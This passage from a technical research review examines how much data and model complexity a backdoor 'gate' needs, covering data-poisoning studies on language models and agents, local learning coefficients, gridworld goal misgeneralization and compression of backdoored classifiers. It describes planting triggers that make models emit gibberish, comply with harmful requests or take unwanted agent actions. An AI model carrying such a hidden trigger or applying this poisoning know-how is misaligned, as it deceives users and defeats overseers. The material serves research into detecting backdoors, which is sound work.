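The code also handles the trigger's name differently from the arithmetic in the previous section, because Bob has the inputs from the start and the triggers are in them. If a payload follows a 64-token prompt, the learner needs at most 6 bits to identify which of those tokens matters, whereas naming one token out of 100,000 took 16.6 bits. Subtracting 16.6 bits from a prequential cost to remove the trigger's name would therefore probably remove too much.

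### When a gate pays for itself

Suppose a payload costs 100 bits to learn if it applies everywhere and 300 bits behind a gate. The gate adds 200 bits once, but it also improves the model's predictions, and suppose that this saves an average of 0.01 bits per example. After N examples, leaving out whatever both models spend alike, the total costs are:

- without the gate: 100 + 0.01N bits
- with the gate: 300 bits

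These are equal when N = 200 ÷ 0.01 = 20,000. With 5,000 examples the ungated model is the better bargain, at 150 bits in total. With 100,000 it costs 1,100 bits, and the gate has paid for itself several times over. (Singular learning theory has a crossover formula of its own, based on the LLC.)

A saving as small as 0.01 bits per example can come from fixing rare mistakes that each add many bits of loss. If the ungated model is wrong on one example in 1,000, and each mistake adds 10 bits, the average loss is 0.01 bits per example. More generally, according to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, learning something that saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs saves about π × Δ bits per example.

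The first 20,000 examples contain 20 such mistakes. At 10 bits each, they add up to 200 bits, which is what it takes to specify the gate. If the mistakes were ten times rarer, the break-even point would move to 200,000 examples, which would again contain 20 mistakes. So if networks follow this calculation, learning a gate should take a roughly fixed number of examples in which the gate makes a difference, however much other data there is.

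### Digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch from a simple solution to a complex one when this kind of accounting predicts it. Their networks look at a handwritten digit and decide whether it is below 5. Each image comes from one of two environments and contains three clues:

- the shape of the digit, which determines the answer except where the experimenters deliberately flip some labels
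- the digit's color: in one environment low digits are green and high ones red, and in the other the colors are reversed
- a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels, taken at random from a set of patterns that belongs to that environment alone

Color doesn't help predict the answer if both environments are equally common and the network can't tell them apart. A network that has learned which watermarks belong to which environment can interpret the color correctly every time. This is a conditional behavior, and the watermark is the trigger that determines what red means.

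In the experiment most relevant to gates, the two environments were equally common and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels. The robust model uses only shape, so it works in any environment, but the flipped labels limit it to 85% accuracy and it needs at least 0.61 bits per example to encode the labels. The environment-inferring model uses the watermark and the color, and it can be right every time because the color follows the flipped label. It would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks, and it has to learn 100 arbitrary patterns, 50 for each environment. The researchers therefore predicted that networks would switch from shape to the watermark as the data grew.

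In a second experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment, and there were no watermarks or flipped labels. Color alone gives the right answer 75% of the time and is very easy to learn, while shape is always right but harder to learn. Here more data should make a network more robust by getting it to rely on shape instead of color.

To obtain the predictions, Marty and colleagues first measured the cost of each solution separately. They shuffled every clue except the relevant one, so that a network could learn only that clue, then trained networks from scratch on larger and larger samples and calculated the area above the final level. They added each solution's running cost on the original data and found the sample size at which the solution with the lowest total cost changed. They also allowed for half-learned solutions, such as a network that has learned only the rough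 geometry of the digits.

They then trained ordinary networks on the unshuffled data. To see which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time in the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switch is the sample size at which shuffling the new clue starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Since the costs came from different training data, the prediction and observation could have disagreed, even though both depend on how quickly networks learn.

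Across all the variations tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The switching points also shifted as expected. Larger sets of watermarks delayed the move away from shape, and more flipped labels brought it forward. In the second experiment, networks abandoned color sooner when it was less reliable.

This is the best evidence so far that a prequential cost, measured in isolation, can predict when a network will start using a condition. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate solutions use entirely separate clues, so the predicted switches are abrupt, while real networks change gradually and use a mixture of clues near the switch. Real tasks also have many partly reliable clues that interact. The researchers used only toy images and small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each point on a learning curve required training new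 networks until they stopped improving. Their watermark also differs from a typical planted trigger. It was present in every image and helped with a large share of them, whereas a planted trigger is typically rare, and the network that has to learn it has usually already been trained on a good deal else.

### Counting poisoned examples in language models

For large language models, researchers have mostly reported plain counts of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, among the ordinary training documents. They considered the backdoor to work if the trigger raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable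 its text is, by more than 50.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, where the rise exceeded 200, but did not work with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

In most of these runs, larger models were trained on more text, so their greater ability to learn from few examples might have offset the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues partly ruled this out by also training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the results were similar. Fine-tuning gives a cleaner test because the model stays the same. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack needed between 50 and 90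 triggered examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. According to a formula they fitted to these results, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number required by only about five. They warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well.

This is roughly what the break-even calculation implies, but the number of examples also depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of examples required for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In another experiment, packing more poisoned examples into each training batch raised the number required, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate steps on them. Prequential cost also depends on training, since a model can learn from the same data at different speeds under different procedures, so both measures are comparable only between models trained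 in the same way.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theoretical reason why so little poisoned data is enough. They exactly solve a model of a single artificial neuron that responds to the square of one feature of its input. If training leaves that feature fixed at random, making poisoned examples 10,000 times rarer requires a trigger 100 times as strong. If the feature adapts to the data, it lines up with the trigger, and a trigger 10 times as strong is enough. They found the same ordering in networks trained on small images. Networks that can learn new features therefore learn a gate more easily. However, the analysis assumes unlimited data, so it includes only the share of poisoned examples, not their number. For a trigger of fixed strength, success still falls as that share falls, and the theory can't explain why the number required is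 nearly constant.

An agent's actions are a more complicated payload than gibberish. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take an unwanted action after a trigger, varying the numbers of triggered and ordinary examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 triggered examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, and success became common from about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of triggered examples, and showed no steady trend with their share of the training data. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same numbers of examples and nearly the same final training loss had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. A threshold estimated from a single run could therefore be badly off.

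### Separating the payload from the gate

These counts measure the data needed to learn the whole conditional behavior, not the gate alone. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents had to teach the model to produce gibberish, recognize the phrase and connect the two. Souly and colleagues did not train a model to produce gibberish unconditionally, so their results don't show how much of the data each part required. The gate may account for nearly all of it or very little. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. The higher threshold for the agent's action doesn't settle this, because its payload, trigger, model and training method were all different.

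Training a matched pair of models would separate the cost of the gate from the cost of the payload. Both models would see the same inputs, including the trigger phrases, but the gated model would learn to produce the payload only after the trigger, and the ungated model would learn to produce it after every input. The area under the gated model's learning curve minus the area under the ungated model's estimates the cost of the gate. A second pair, trained on a trivial payload such as a single fixed word, would check that estimate. Suppose the areas are 300 bits gated and 100 bits ungated for the complex payload, and 220 and 20 bits for the trivial one. Both pairs then put the cost of the gate at 200 bits. If the two estimates disagreed, the payload and the gate would be sharing mechanisms or interfering with each other, and the gate would have no single cost.

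Kaneko has come closest to such a design. Those experiments kept the payload fixed as a short phrase and varied the complexity of the trigger condition. Kaneko also measured how many labeled examples a defender needs to reconstruct the condition alone. For both simple and complex conditions, this number was within one step of the attacker's on the grid of sample sizes. This suggests that most of the examples the attacker needs are for learning the condition rather than the phrase. One shouldn't expect the same for a payload that takes more learning, such as writing insecure code.

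The numbers of triggered and ordinary examples also provide different information. Let the payload cost P bits and the gate G bits, and let every wrong answer cost s bits. With T triggered examples and B ordinary ones, the total costs are:

| Model | Cost of the model | Cost of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Never shows the payload | 0 | sT |
| Always shows the payload | P | sB |
| Shows it only after the trigger | P + G | 0 |

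The gated model beats the one that never shows the payload when sT > P + G, and it beats the one that always shows it when sB > G. With P = 100, G = 200 and s = 10, it needs more than 30 triggered examples and more than 20 ordinary ones to beat both. Because P affects only the number of triggered examples needed, an experimenter could measure the gate by itself by supplying plenty of triggered examples and gradually adding ordinary ones until the payload stops appearing on ordinary inputs.

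Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of ordinary examples and found that the payload appeared on ordinary prompts when there were too few. Among models that had learned the payload, 31 of 36 showed it on at most 2% of ordinary prompts when triggered examples did not outnumber ordinary ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. So ordinary examples make the behavior conditional, as the table suggests. But in the table a fixed number of ordinary examples is enough, however many triggered ones there are, while in these runs the boundary depended on which kind was more numerous. That boundary can't be converted directly into a value for G.

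Both P and G also depend on what the model knew beforehand. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers the penalty for a complex solution because the network has already learned part of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* previews an experiment in which first teaching models multiplication in another notation reduced the information they needed for the main task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A gate may likewise take less information to learn when the model already has the concept it depends on.

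### Class imbalance and memorization

The leak may have more to do with class imbalance than with the gate's simplicity cost. A network that can't yet distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones does best by producing the payload about as often as it appeared in training. If most training examples contain the payload, it becomes the default and a weak gate leaks it on ordinary inputs, whereas if most are ordinary, a weak gate misses triggers. This would explain why the boundary in the 161 runs depended on which kind of example was in the majority.

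Imbalance is a less convincing explanation for the near-constant number of triggered examples. Kaneko notes that it doesn't change how sample complexity scales, and in the German experiment the number required stayed in the same range while the share of triggered examples varied widely. Another fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues is weaker evidence against imbalance than it looks. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of triggered examples. They increased the harmless data a hundredfold but always included equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, so the two kinds of example that the gate has to distinguish stayed in balance.

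In a matched pair, the payload appears in a minority of the gated model's training examples and in all of the other model's. The gated model may learn more slowly just because fewer of its examples contain the payload. Repeating the measurement with the trigger in, say, 5%, 20% and 50% of examples would show how much of the difference in area comes from this imbalance.

Memorization could also make the gate's simplicity cost look higher than it is. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve backdoored models and found that they reproduced triggered training examples more accurately than ordinary ones, and in greater variety. Some of what a model learns from a few hundred poisoned examples may therefore be the examples themselves. It must learn more than that, because the payload also appears after the trigger in new prompts.

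The area under the loss curve and above the final loss depends on whether that final loss is measured on the training data or on new data. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 random yes-or-no answers, which take about 1,000 bits to send. If it memorizes them all, its final loss on the training data is zero, and the area above that level is 1,000 bits. Its loss on new data is still 1 bit per answer, and the area above that level is zero. Yang and colleagues use the first figure, which includes everything the weights have stored. The second, called excess description length, includes only what carries over to new examples, so it is the better choice for measuring a gate. As a control, an experimenter can shuffle the triggers so that they no longer predict the payload. There is then no gate to learn, so any bits still measured must come from something else.

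Even a gate that works on new prompts may not be the one the experimenter intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the payload. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time, and a vertical bar from the intended tag was enough. To learn that gate, the model only has to learn to detect a vertical bar. Souly and colleagues tested for this with similar but incorrect triggers. Their fine-tuned models mostly ignored these, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model they poisoned during pretraining responded to some of them at first and became more precise after further training on clean text.

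## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely the weights must be set for a network to keep its low loss. It depends on the final weights, whereas prequential code length adds up the errors the network makes while it is learning. If a gate relies on precisely set weights, the gated model in a matched pair should have the higher LLC.

### Volume near a solution

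Start from the trained weights w* and let the loss rise by at most ε. The nearby weight settings that stay within this allowance fill a region of volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε does. For small ε the volume follows a power law,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side.) Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe λ informally as the number of extra bits it takes to halve an already small error. With λ = 5, halving ε leaves 1/32 of the volume, so picking out the region takes five more bits. This is also why a network with a low LLC should tolerate having its weights stored roughly, which links the LLC to compressibility.

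Two made-up losses, each with two weights, show how much λ can vary:

- The loss w₁² + w₂² rises in every direction from its minimum at zero. The low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Statisticians call such a minimum regular, and with d weights it always has λ = d/2.
- The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, because if either weight is zero the other can be anything. The low-loss region is a cross whose area shrinks like ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

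In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the disc covers 0.008% of the area and the cross covers 19% when the allowance is 0.0001. Making the allowance 16 times stricter removes fifteen sixteenths of the disc's area but only about half of the cross's.

Neural networks are more like the second example. Their weights can change in many ways without changing what they compute, so λ is usually well below half the number of weights. Older measures of flatness use the curvature of the loss at the minimum, but the second loss has no curvature at zero, so they cannot measure how fast the cross shrinks. Unlike many curvature measures, the LLC also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

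Unlike the VC dimension, which describes a whole class of functions, the LLC describes one setting of the weights. It also doesn't depend on the constant c. Two solutions whose regions shrink at the same rate have the same LLC even if one region is 1,024 times larger, whereas a measure based on share of parameter space would put them 10 bits apart.

### The free energy formula

An idealized Bayesian learner starts with its belief spread over all weight settings and reweights them according to how well each predicts the data. After n examples, a setting whose average loss exceeds that of w* by ε has lost a factor of e^(−nε) relative to w*. Only settings within about 1/n of the loss at w* still matter, and they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. If L is the average loss at w*, the belief concentrated near w* is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the natural logarithm gives the free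 energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner favors the region with the lowest free energy. For this ideal learner, free energy equals prequential code length, apart from the choice of unit. The first term is the length needed to encode the data once the solution is known, and the second is the length needed to encode the model. At a million examples, each unit of LLC adds about 20 bits.

In reinforcement learning, regret takes the place of loss. An agent's regret G is how far its average return (its total reward, with later rewards counting for less) falls short of the best possible. Consider a simple policy and a more complex one that earns more. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra LLC of the complex one. Their free energies are equal when n* × δG = δλ × log n*, or

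n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

With fewer than n* examples, the simple policy has the higher posterior probability, and with more, the complex one does. These probabilities depend exponentially on free energy, so the switch can be abrupt. The break-even calculation for gates had the same form, but the penalty for the gate was fixed, whereas here it grows slowly with the number of examples.

If the two solutions fit equally well, there is no crossover, and the simpler one is favored by a factor of n^δλ. If a gate added half a unit of LLC without improving the fit, the odds against it would be 1,000 to one after a million examples and would double each time the data quadrupled. On this account, more data makes an unrewarded gate less likely, but only if the gate raises the LLC. If the gate's weights are never used during training and have no effect on the training loss, the gate may take up a fixed share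 of the volume without changing how fast the volume shrinks.

The number of possible triggers also contributes a constant to the free energy. If 100,000 gates are equally good, together they have a free energy lower than that of any one gate by log 100,000, or 11.5. At a million examples, that offsets an LLC difference of only about 0.8.

A preference for low LLC doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Elliott and colleagues consider an agent trained in many recognizable environments, where the best policy would identify each one and act accordingly. Acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler to represent than many tailored policies, and training might favor it even though it gets less reward. The agent would then have lost its conditional behavior, but acquiring resources in every environment is arguably worse.

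### Estimating the LLC by sampling

It isn't feasible to measure the volume directly in a network with thousands or millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises:

1. Record the loss L(w*) of the trained network.
2. Take a small step from the current weights. The step combines a push toward lower loss, calculated from a small batch of examples, a pull back toward w*, and random noise.
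3. Repeat this thousands of times, discarding the early steps, in which the loss is still climbing.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps.
5. Multiply the rise in average loss above L(w*) by nβ, where β is usually 1/log n.

The procedure in the second step, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, visits weight settings roughly in proportion to e^(−nβL), apart from the effect of the pull. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average rise in loss under that weighting is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,686, and an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of 87.

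The result depends on settings that the experimenter has to choose.

| Setting | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The sampler does not spread out enough, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors push the estimate up, sometimes without limit |
| Number of steps | The loss is still climbing, and the estimate is too low | Nothing worse than wasted computing time |
| Pull toward w* | The sampler may find a better solution, and the estimate can turn negative | The pull drowns out the loss, and the estimate loses touch with the local geometry |

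Lau and colleagues consider step size the most important of these. They check it with an acceptance rate borrowed from a related sampling method, aiming for 0.90 to 0.95. A low rate is a sign of numerical error and means the steps should be smaller, although their appendix appears to swap the advice for low and high rates.

### Checks against exact values

Mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficient for very few kinds of network. One is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely matched the exact values across the whole range. This is good evidence that the sampler can work at scale. However, a deep linear network can only compute what a single matrix could, so it can't produce the sharp on-off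 response that a gate needs.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives LLC formulas for a small network whose hidden units square their inputs. The networks were trained to add two numbers modulo a prime p. With K hidden units, the predicted LLC of a typical fully trained solution is K(3p − 1)/2. The estimated LLC rose linearly with both p and K, which supports the predicted scaling but does not confirm the exact values.

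These networks first memorize their training examples and only much later learn to add, a delay known as grokking. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated LLC peaked and then fell as the networks began to generalize, while training accuracy stayed flat. They interpret this as a move from a complex solution to a simpler one, but their formulas don't predict the fall. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the typical trained solution has an LLC of 80,896, while the memorizing solution has an LLC of at most 27,136 because that calculation treats the hidden weights as frozen. The trained solution would have the lower LLC only if the network effectively used fewer than about 344 of its hidden units. They warn, however, that real solutions may have a lower LLC than the typical value.

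Ordinary networks have no known exact LLC to check estimates against, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between models that differ in one respect. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the LLC, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. Two models trained with different optimizer settings could therefore differ in LLC even if neither has a gate.

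### The cheese-in-the-corner experiment

Elliott and colleagues (January 2026, revised November 2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning and tested its qualitative predictions in a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares. Their experiments provide the clearest measurements of how the LLC changes as a policy becomes more dependent on its surroundings.

A mouse moves up, down, left or right on an 11 by 11 grid until it reaches a piece of cheese. The reward is 1, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step after the first, so shorter routes earn more. A mixing parameter α controls where the cheese appears. With probability 1 − α it is in the top-left corner, and otherwise it can be anywhere. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly.

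At α = 0 the network never sees cheese outside the corner and learns to go to the corner regardless, a case of goal misgeneralization. At α = 1 the corner has no special status. In between, training typically went through three phases:

- In phase 1 the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2 it heads for the top-left corner by a shortest route, and passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on such a route.
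- In phase 3 it takes a shortest route to the cheese, wherever that is.

Regret stayed nearly constant within each phase and dropped sharply between phases. The estimated LLC rose sharply as regret dropped. The estimates below are for 25 networks trained from different random starts with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Phase | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | 126 | 47 |
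| 3 | 329 | 85 |

Even the last figure is far below the LLC of a regular minimum, which would be nearly 99,000 for a network with 197,444 weights.

The LLC was not simply a rescaling of regret. If the two were linearly related, the rise in LLC per unit of regret would be the same at both transitions, but a statistical test on 23 of the networks firmly rejected that equality. The LLC also did not follow the overall size of the weights, which grew steadily without jumps.

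There is still a reason to be careful with the absolute numbers. Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000, so an LLC of 329 means that the sampler raised average regret by 0.33, in a game where the highest possible return is 1. That is a large disturbance, but the LLC is defined in terms of very small ones. Returns also can't fall below zero, so an estimate can't exceed 1,000 times the policy's average return, and the maximum possible estimate is lower for a poor policy than for a good one. Elliott and colleagues recognize a related problem, which is that a sampler that strays too far mostly encounters generic bad policies. The estimates are best read as a comparison of how easily the same amount of perturbation damages each policy.

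### Predicting the switch

We can use the free energy formula to predict when an ideal learner would switch from preferring the corner-seeking policy to preferring the cheese-seeking one. The mean LLCs of phases 2 and 3 differ by 203. If we assume a regret difference of 0.05 for illustration, then n*/log n* = 203 ÷ 0.05 = 4,060, so the switch would happen at an n* of about 43,000 trajectories (complete attempts at the game).

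The actual regret difference must be larger. A phase 2 mouse never moves down or right, so it fails to reach the cheese in about 71% of the games where the cheese can be anywhere, or about 42% of all games at α = 0.6. The difference is therefore near 0.37, and the predicted switch comes at only about 4,600 trajectories.

Real training took far longer than the predicted 43,000 trajectories, which correspond to at most 18 updates, since each update used at least 2,400. In a later set of 105 runs with the same α and γ, only 35% had reached phase 3 by checkpoint 5,000, after at least 12 million trajectories. The ideal learner compares all policies at once, whereas gradient descent moves from one to the next in small steps. Elliott and colleagues leave open exactly how the two are related. The predicted number also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would move the illustrative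 switch from 43,000 trajectories to about 20,000 without changing which policy is best.

The formula is better at predicting whether a change will make the switch between phases earlier or later than at predicting exactly when the switch will happen. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the penalty for slow routes, which narrows the regret gap between phases 1 and 2 and should delay the switch, and it did. According to a line that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 delayed phase 2 by about 755 updates.

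The theorem behind the formula covers games like this one, where moves have predictable results, but not most games of chance. At a policy that is only locally optimal, such as the phase 2 policy, it also requires a further condition that one has to verify separately.

### What the rise in LLC measures

In phase 3, the mouse's route depends on where the cheese is, but its goal is the same in every environment. The rise from 28 to 329 therefore measures the complexity added by making behavior depend on the input. This includes learning to detect the cheese but not adding a second goal.

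Some runs passed briefly through a policy that was optimal in only half of the cases, for example whenever the mouse was level with the cheese or to its right. This is closer to a conditional behavior, and it arose without anyone deliberately training it in. But the agent was still partway through learning a single goal, and the published averages cover only the three main phases.

Another experiment is more relevant to goals that training never distinguishes. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC again using only games with the cheese in the corner. The policies of phases 2 and 3 are both optimal in those games, so they have the same regret. But the estimate often jumped or changed slope when the network moved from one phase to the other. This suggests that the LLC can reveal a difference between two networks even on inputs where they perform equally well. The estimates varied much more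 than before, both within a phase and between runs, so anyone looking at a single network could easily miss such a difference or see one that wasn't there.

The LLC also fell gradually during phase 3 of every run, even though the policy stayed essentially fixed. Training had apparently found simpler ways to represent the same policy. The LLC depends on how a network implements a behavior, so it can be higher soon after the network learns the behavior than it is later. A gated model that learned its payload late could therefore look more complex than its partner just because it had less time to simplify.

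### Susceptibilities

A single LLC for the whole network can't show which part handles a particular environment. A refined LLC measures one component, such as a layer, by perturbing only that component's weights and holding the rest fixed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses refined LLCs to track how the attention heads in a small language model, which move information between words, took on different roles.

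Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, go a step further and ask how a component's LLC responds to a change in the mix of environments. They imagine making one starting position s slightly more common, so that the mix Λ becomes

(1 − h)Λ + h × (always start at s)

for a small h. The susceptibility of a component to s is, up to a scale factor, the rate at which its refined LLC changes as h grows from zero. If it is positive, more games from s would make the component more complex, and if it is negative, they would make it simpler. The exact LLC can't change smoothly, because it is always a ratio of whole numbers, so the susceptibility really describes the version that the sampler estimates.

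Calculating the susceptibility requires no retraining because the sampler already perturbs the weights. For each perturbed setting, the researchers can calculate the regret under both the original and altered mixes. The susceptibility comes from how these two regrets vary together.

In phase 1, when the mouse ignored the cheese, the last layers before the output had the highest refined LLCs. In phase 2, the early layers, which process the picture of the grid, had the highest. This supports the idea that much of the rise in the total LLC comes from learning to process the picture.

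At the start of phase 3, the starting positions split into two groups. Positions from which the old corner-seeking policy already reached the cheese had low susceptibilities, and the others had large positive ones. This split wasn't visible in the mouse's behavior, because it now played well from all of them. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network was using something like a branch, with a simple routine left over from phase 2 for the first group and a more complex one for the second. Such a branch resembles a gate, except that both sides serve the same goal.

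Such divisions also appeared when the training data gave no reason for them. With the cheese equally likely to be anywhere, 79% of 101 networks treated one or two of the four main directions differently from the rest early in training. The directions varied between networks and depended mostly on the initial weights. When the researchers gave an extra 30% of the training mix to games with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that became the only direction treated differently in 77 of 100 networks, compared with about 13% without the change. So a network may divide its inputs internally even when treating them all alike would work equally well. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that training removes every unnecessary condition, though these divisions did not affect which goal the agent pursued.

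Two further experiments suggest that the divisions were real. In the first, the researchers pushed the network's internal activity toward the mirror image of the cheese's position and recorded how strong the push had to be before the mouse stopped heading for the cheese. When the push was applied in the later layers, special directions took a stronger one in about three quarters of the networks. In the second, they removed from training a few starting positions that stood out in phase 1, although the mouse hardly ever succeeded from others like them. This cut the share of runs that reached phase 3 from 91% to 67%. Removing a mirrored set made no significant difference.

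### Doubts about what the LLC tracks

Researchers hope to use the LLC to detect when a network forms a circuit, a group of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. A gate is presumably a small circuit. The gridworld results give some support to this hope, but also reason for caution.

During phase 3, the two groups of starting positions converged and the LLC fell, which suggests that the network was losing its internal branch. In networks trained with the cheese equally likely to be anywhere, the susceptibility test found special directions in 80 of 101 cases early on and in only 2 of 97 at the end. But the directions that were special early on were still harder to steer at the end, and the difference had, if anything, grown. Part of the asymmetry had survived, and neither the LLC nor the susceptibilities detected it. A falling LLC is therefore weak evidence that a conditional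 mechanism has disappeared.

The origin of these branches is also unclear. If they were left over from phase 2, networks that skipped phase 2 should have shown less of the asymmetry in steering, but they showed more.

A change in the LLC during training can also have causes other than a new circuit, and one run is not enough to identify the cause. In informal tests on a toy network that must fit several features into two dimensions, the network's internal structure changed in one clean jump in only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings. When it did, the LLC was higher around the jump than at other times. But the LLC drifted about three times as much at a setting where no such change takes place.

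### Measuring a matched pair

None of these studies compares the LLCs of a matched pair. The gridworld phases differ in regret, in how much the network sees and in how long it has trained, so subtracting one phase's LLC from another's doesn't isolate a gate's contribution.

A direct comparison is difficult because the two models are trained on different target outputs. The LLC is meaningful only near a minimum of some loss, and the gated and ungated models are at minima of different losses. As in the corner-only estimates, an experimenter could estimate both LLCs on triggered inputs alone, where both models should produce the payload and the same loss can be used. A second estimate for each model, on its own full training data, would also include any complexity needed to suppress the payload on other inputs. If the gate raised the LLC only in the second estimate, the added complexity would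 come mostly from that suppression.

Both models would also need the same optimizer and sampler settings, and a similar amount of training after learning the payload. For fine-tuned language models, one could restrict the sampler to the weights that fine-tuning changed, as with a refined LLC. This would leave out most of the complexity the two models share.

The number of runs needed could be a serious obstacle. In phase 3 of the gridworld, LLCs had a standard deviation of 85 between runs. If they varied that much here and a gate added 10, it would take nearly 600 independent pairs for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Pairs fine-tuned from the same starting model, on the same examples in the same order, should vary less, but an experimenter would first have to measure how much less, for instance by fine-tuning several copies of the ungated model.

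## Compressing gated and ungated models

If a gate adds complexity, a gated model should be harder to compress than a matched ungated one. To test this, an experimenter compresses each model step by step until its loss has risen by a set tolerance, then compares their sizes in bits. If the gated model needs 1,200 bits and the ungated one 1,000, the gate has a simplicity cost of 200 bits under that method of compression. Like the LLC, this measure depends only on the finished weights, but it requires repeated measurements of the loss instead of a sampler.

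The answer depends on the method. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, description length is hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because there is no principled, universal measure of their complexity. The paper proves that some objectives lead to optimal compression of any dataset, up to an additive constant, in the limit of growing resources. As with Kolmogorov complexity, though, that constant could be larger than the description length of a gate. Using the same compressor on both models helps, because much of the excess length it adds will be the same for each.

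### Ways to shrink a network

Quantization stores each weight less precisely. The experimenter picks a range from −m to m, divides it into n_q intervals, and rounds every weight to the nearest point on this grid. Storing the result takes about log₂ n_q bits per weight. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 360 million weights from 5.8 billion bits to 1.4 billion.

Factorization replaces a large matrix with a product of thin ones. A standard method, singular value decomposition, writes the matrix as a sum of patterns, each made from one column, one row and a number giving its size, and orders them from largest to smallest. Keeping the largest 100 patterns of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix leaves 200,100 numbers to store instead of a million. The number of patterns kept is the rank of the result.

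Pruning sets some weights to zero, often the smallest ones, or removes whole components such as attention heads.

### Checking triggered inputs separately

Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of inputs, and removing the payload raises the loss by 10 on each of them. The average loss then rises by only 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.5, the compressor could delete both the gate and the payload and use only one fiftieth of the tolerance. In the ungated partner, the payload appears on every input, so removing it would raise the average loss by 10, or 20 times the tolerance. A single average tolerance therefore protects the payload only in the ungated model. The gated model might even look simpler than its partner, because the compressor would have turned it into a clean model.

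Something similar happens to ordinary networks. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Pruning half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 classes rose or fell significantly relative to that average, and the losses were larger than the gains. The images most affected were often unusual or hard to classify. Pruning 90% of weights significantly affected 637 classes, while rounding to 8-bit integers affected no more than 144. So the compression method, and not only the number of bits left, affects which behaviors survive.

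The tolerance should therefore apply separately to the loss on triggered inputs and the loss on ordinary inputs. The loss on ordinary inputs can rise because compression damaged the model in general, or because the gate broke and the payload now appears without the trigger. Counting how often the payload appears on ordinary inputs would distinguish the two.

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) found that a rare behavior does not always disappear first when a model is compressed, using image classifiers with a backdoor. The trigger was a small white square in the corner, which they added to 10% of the training images, and the payload was to answer with one particular class.

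| Images | Measure | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs | Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
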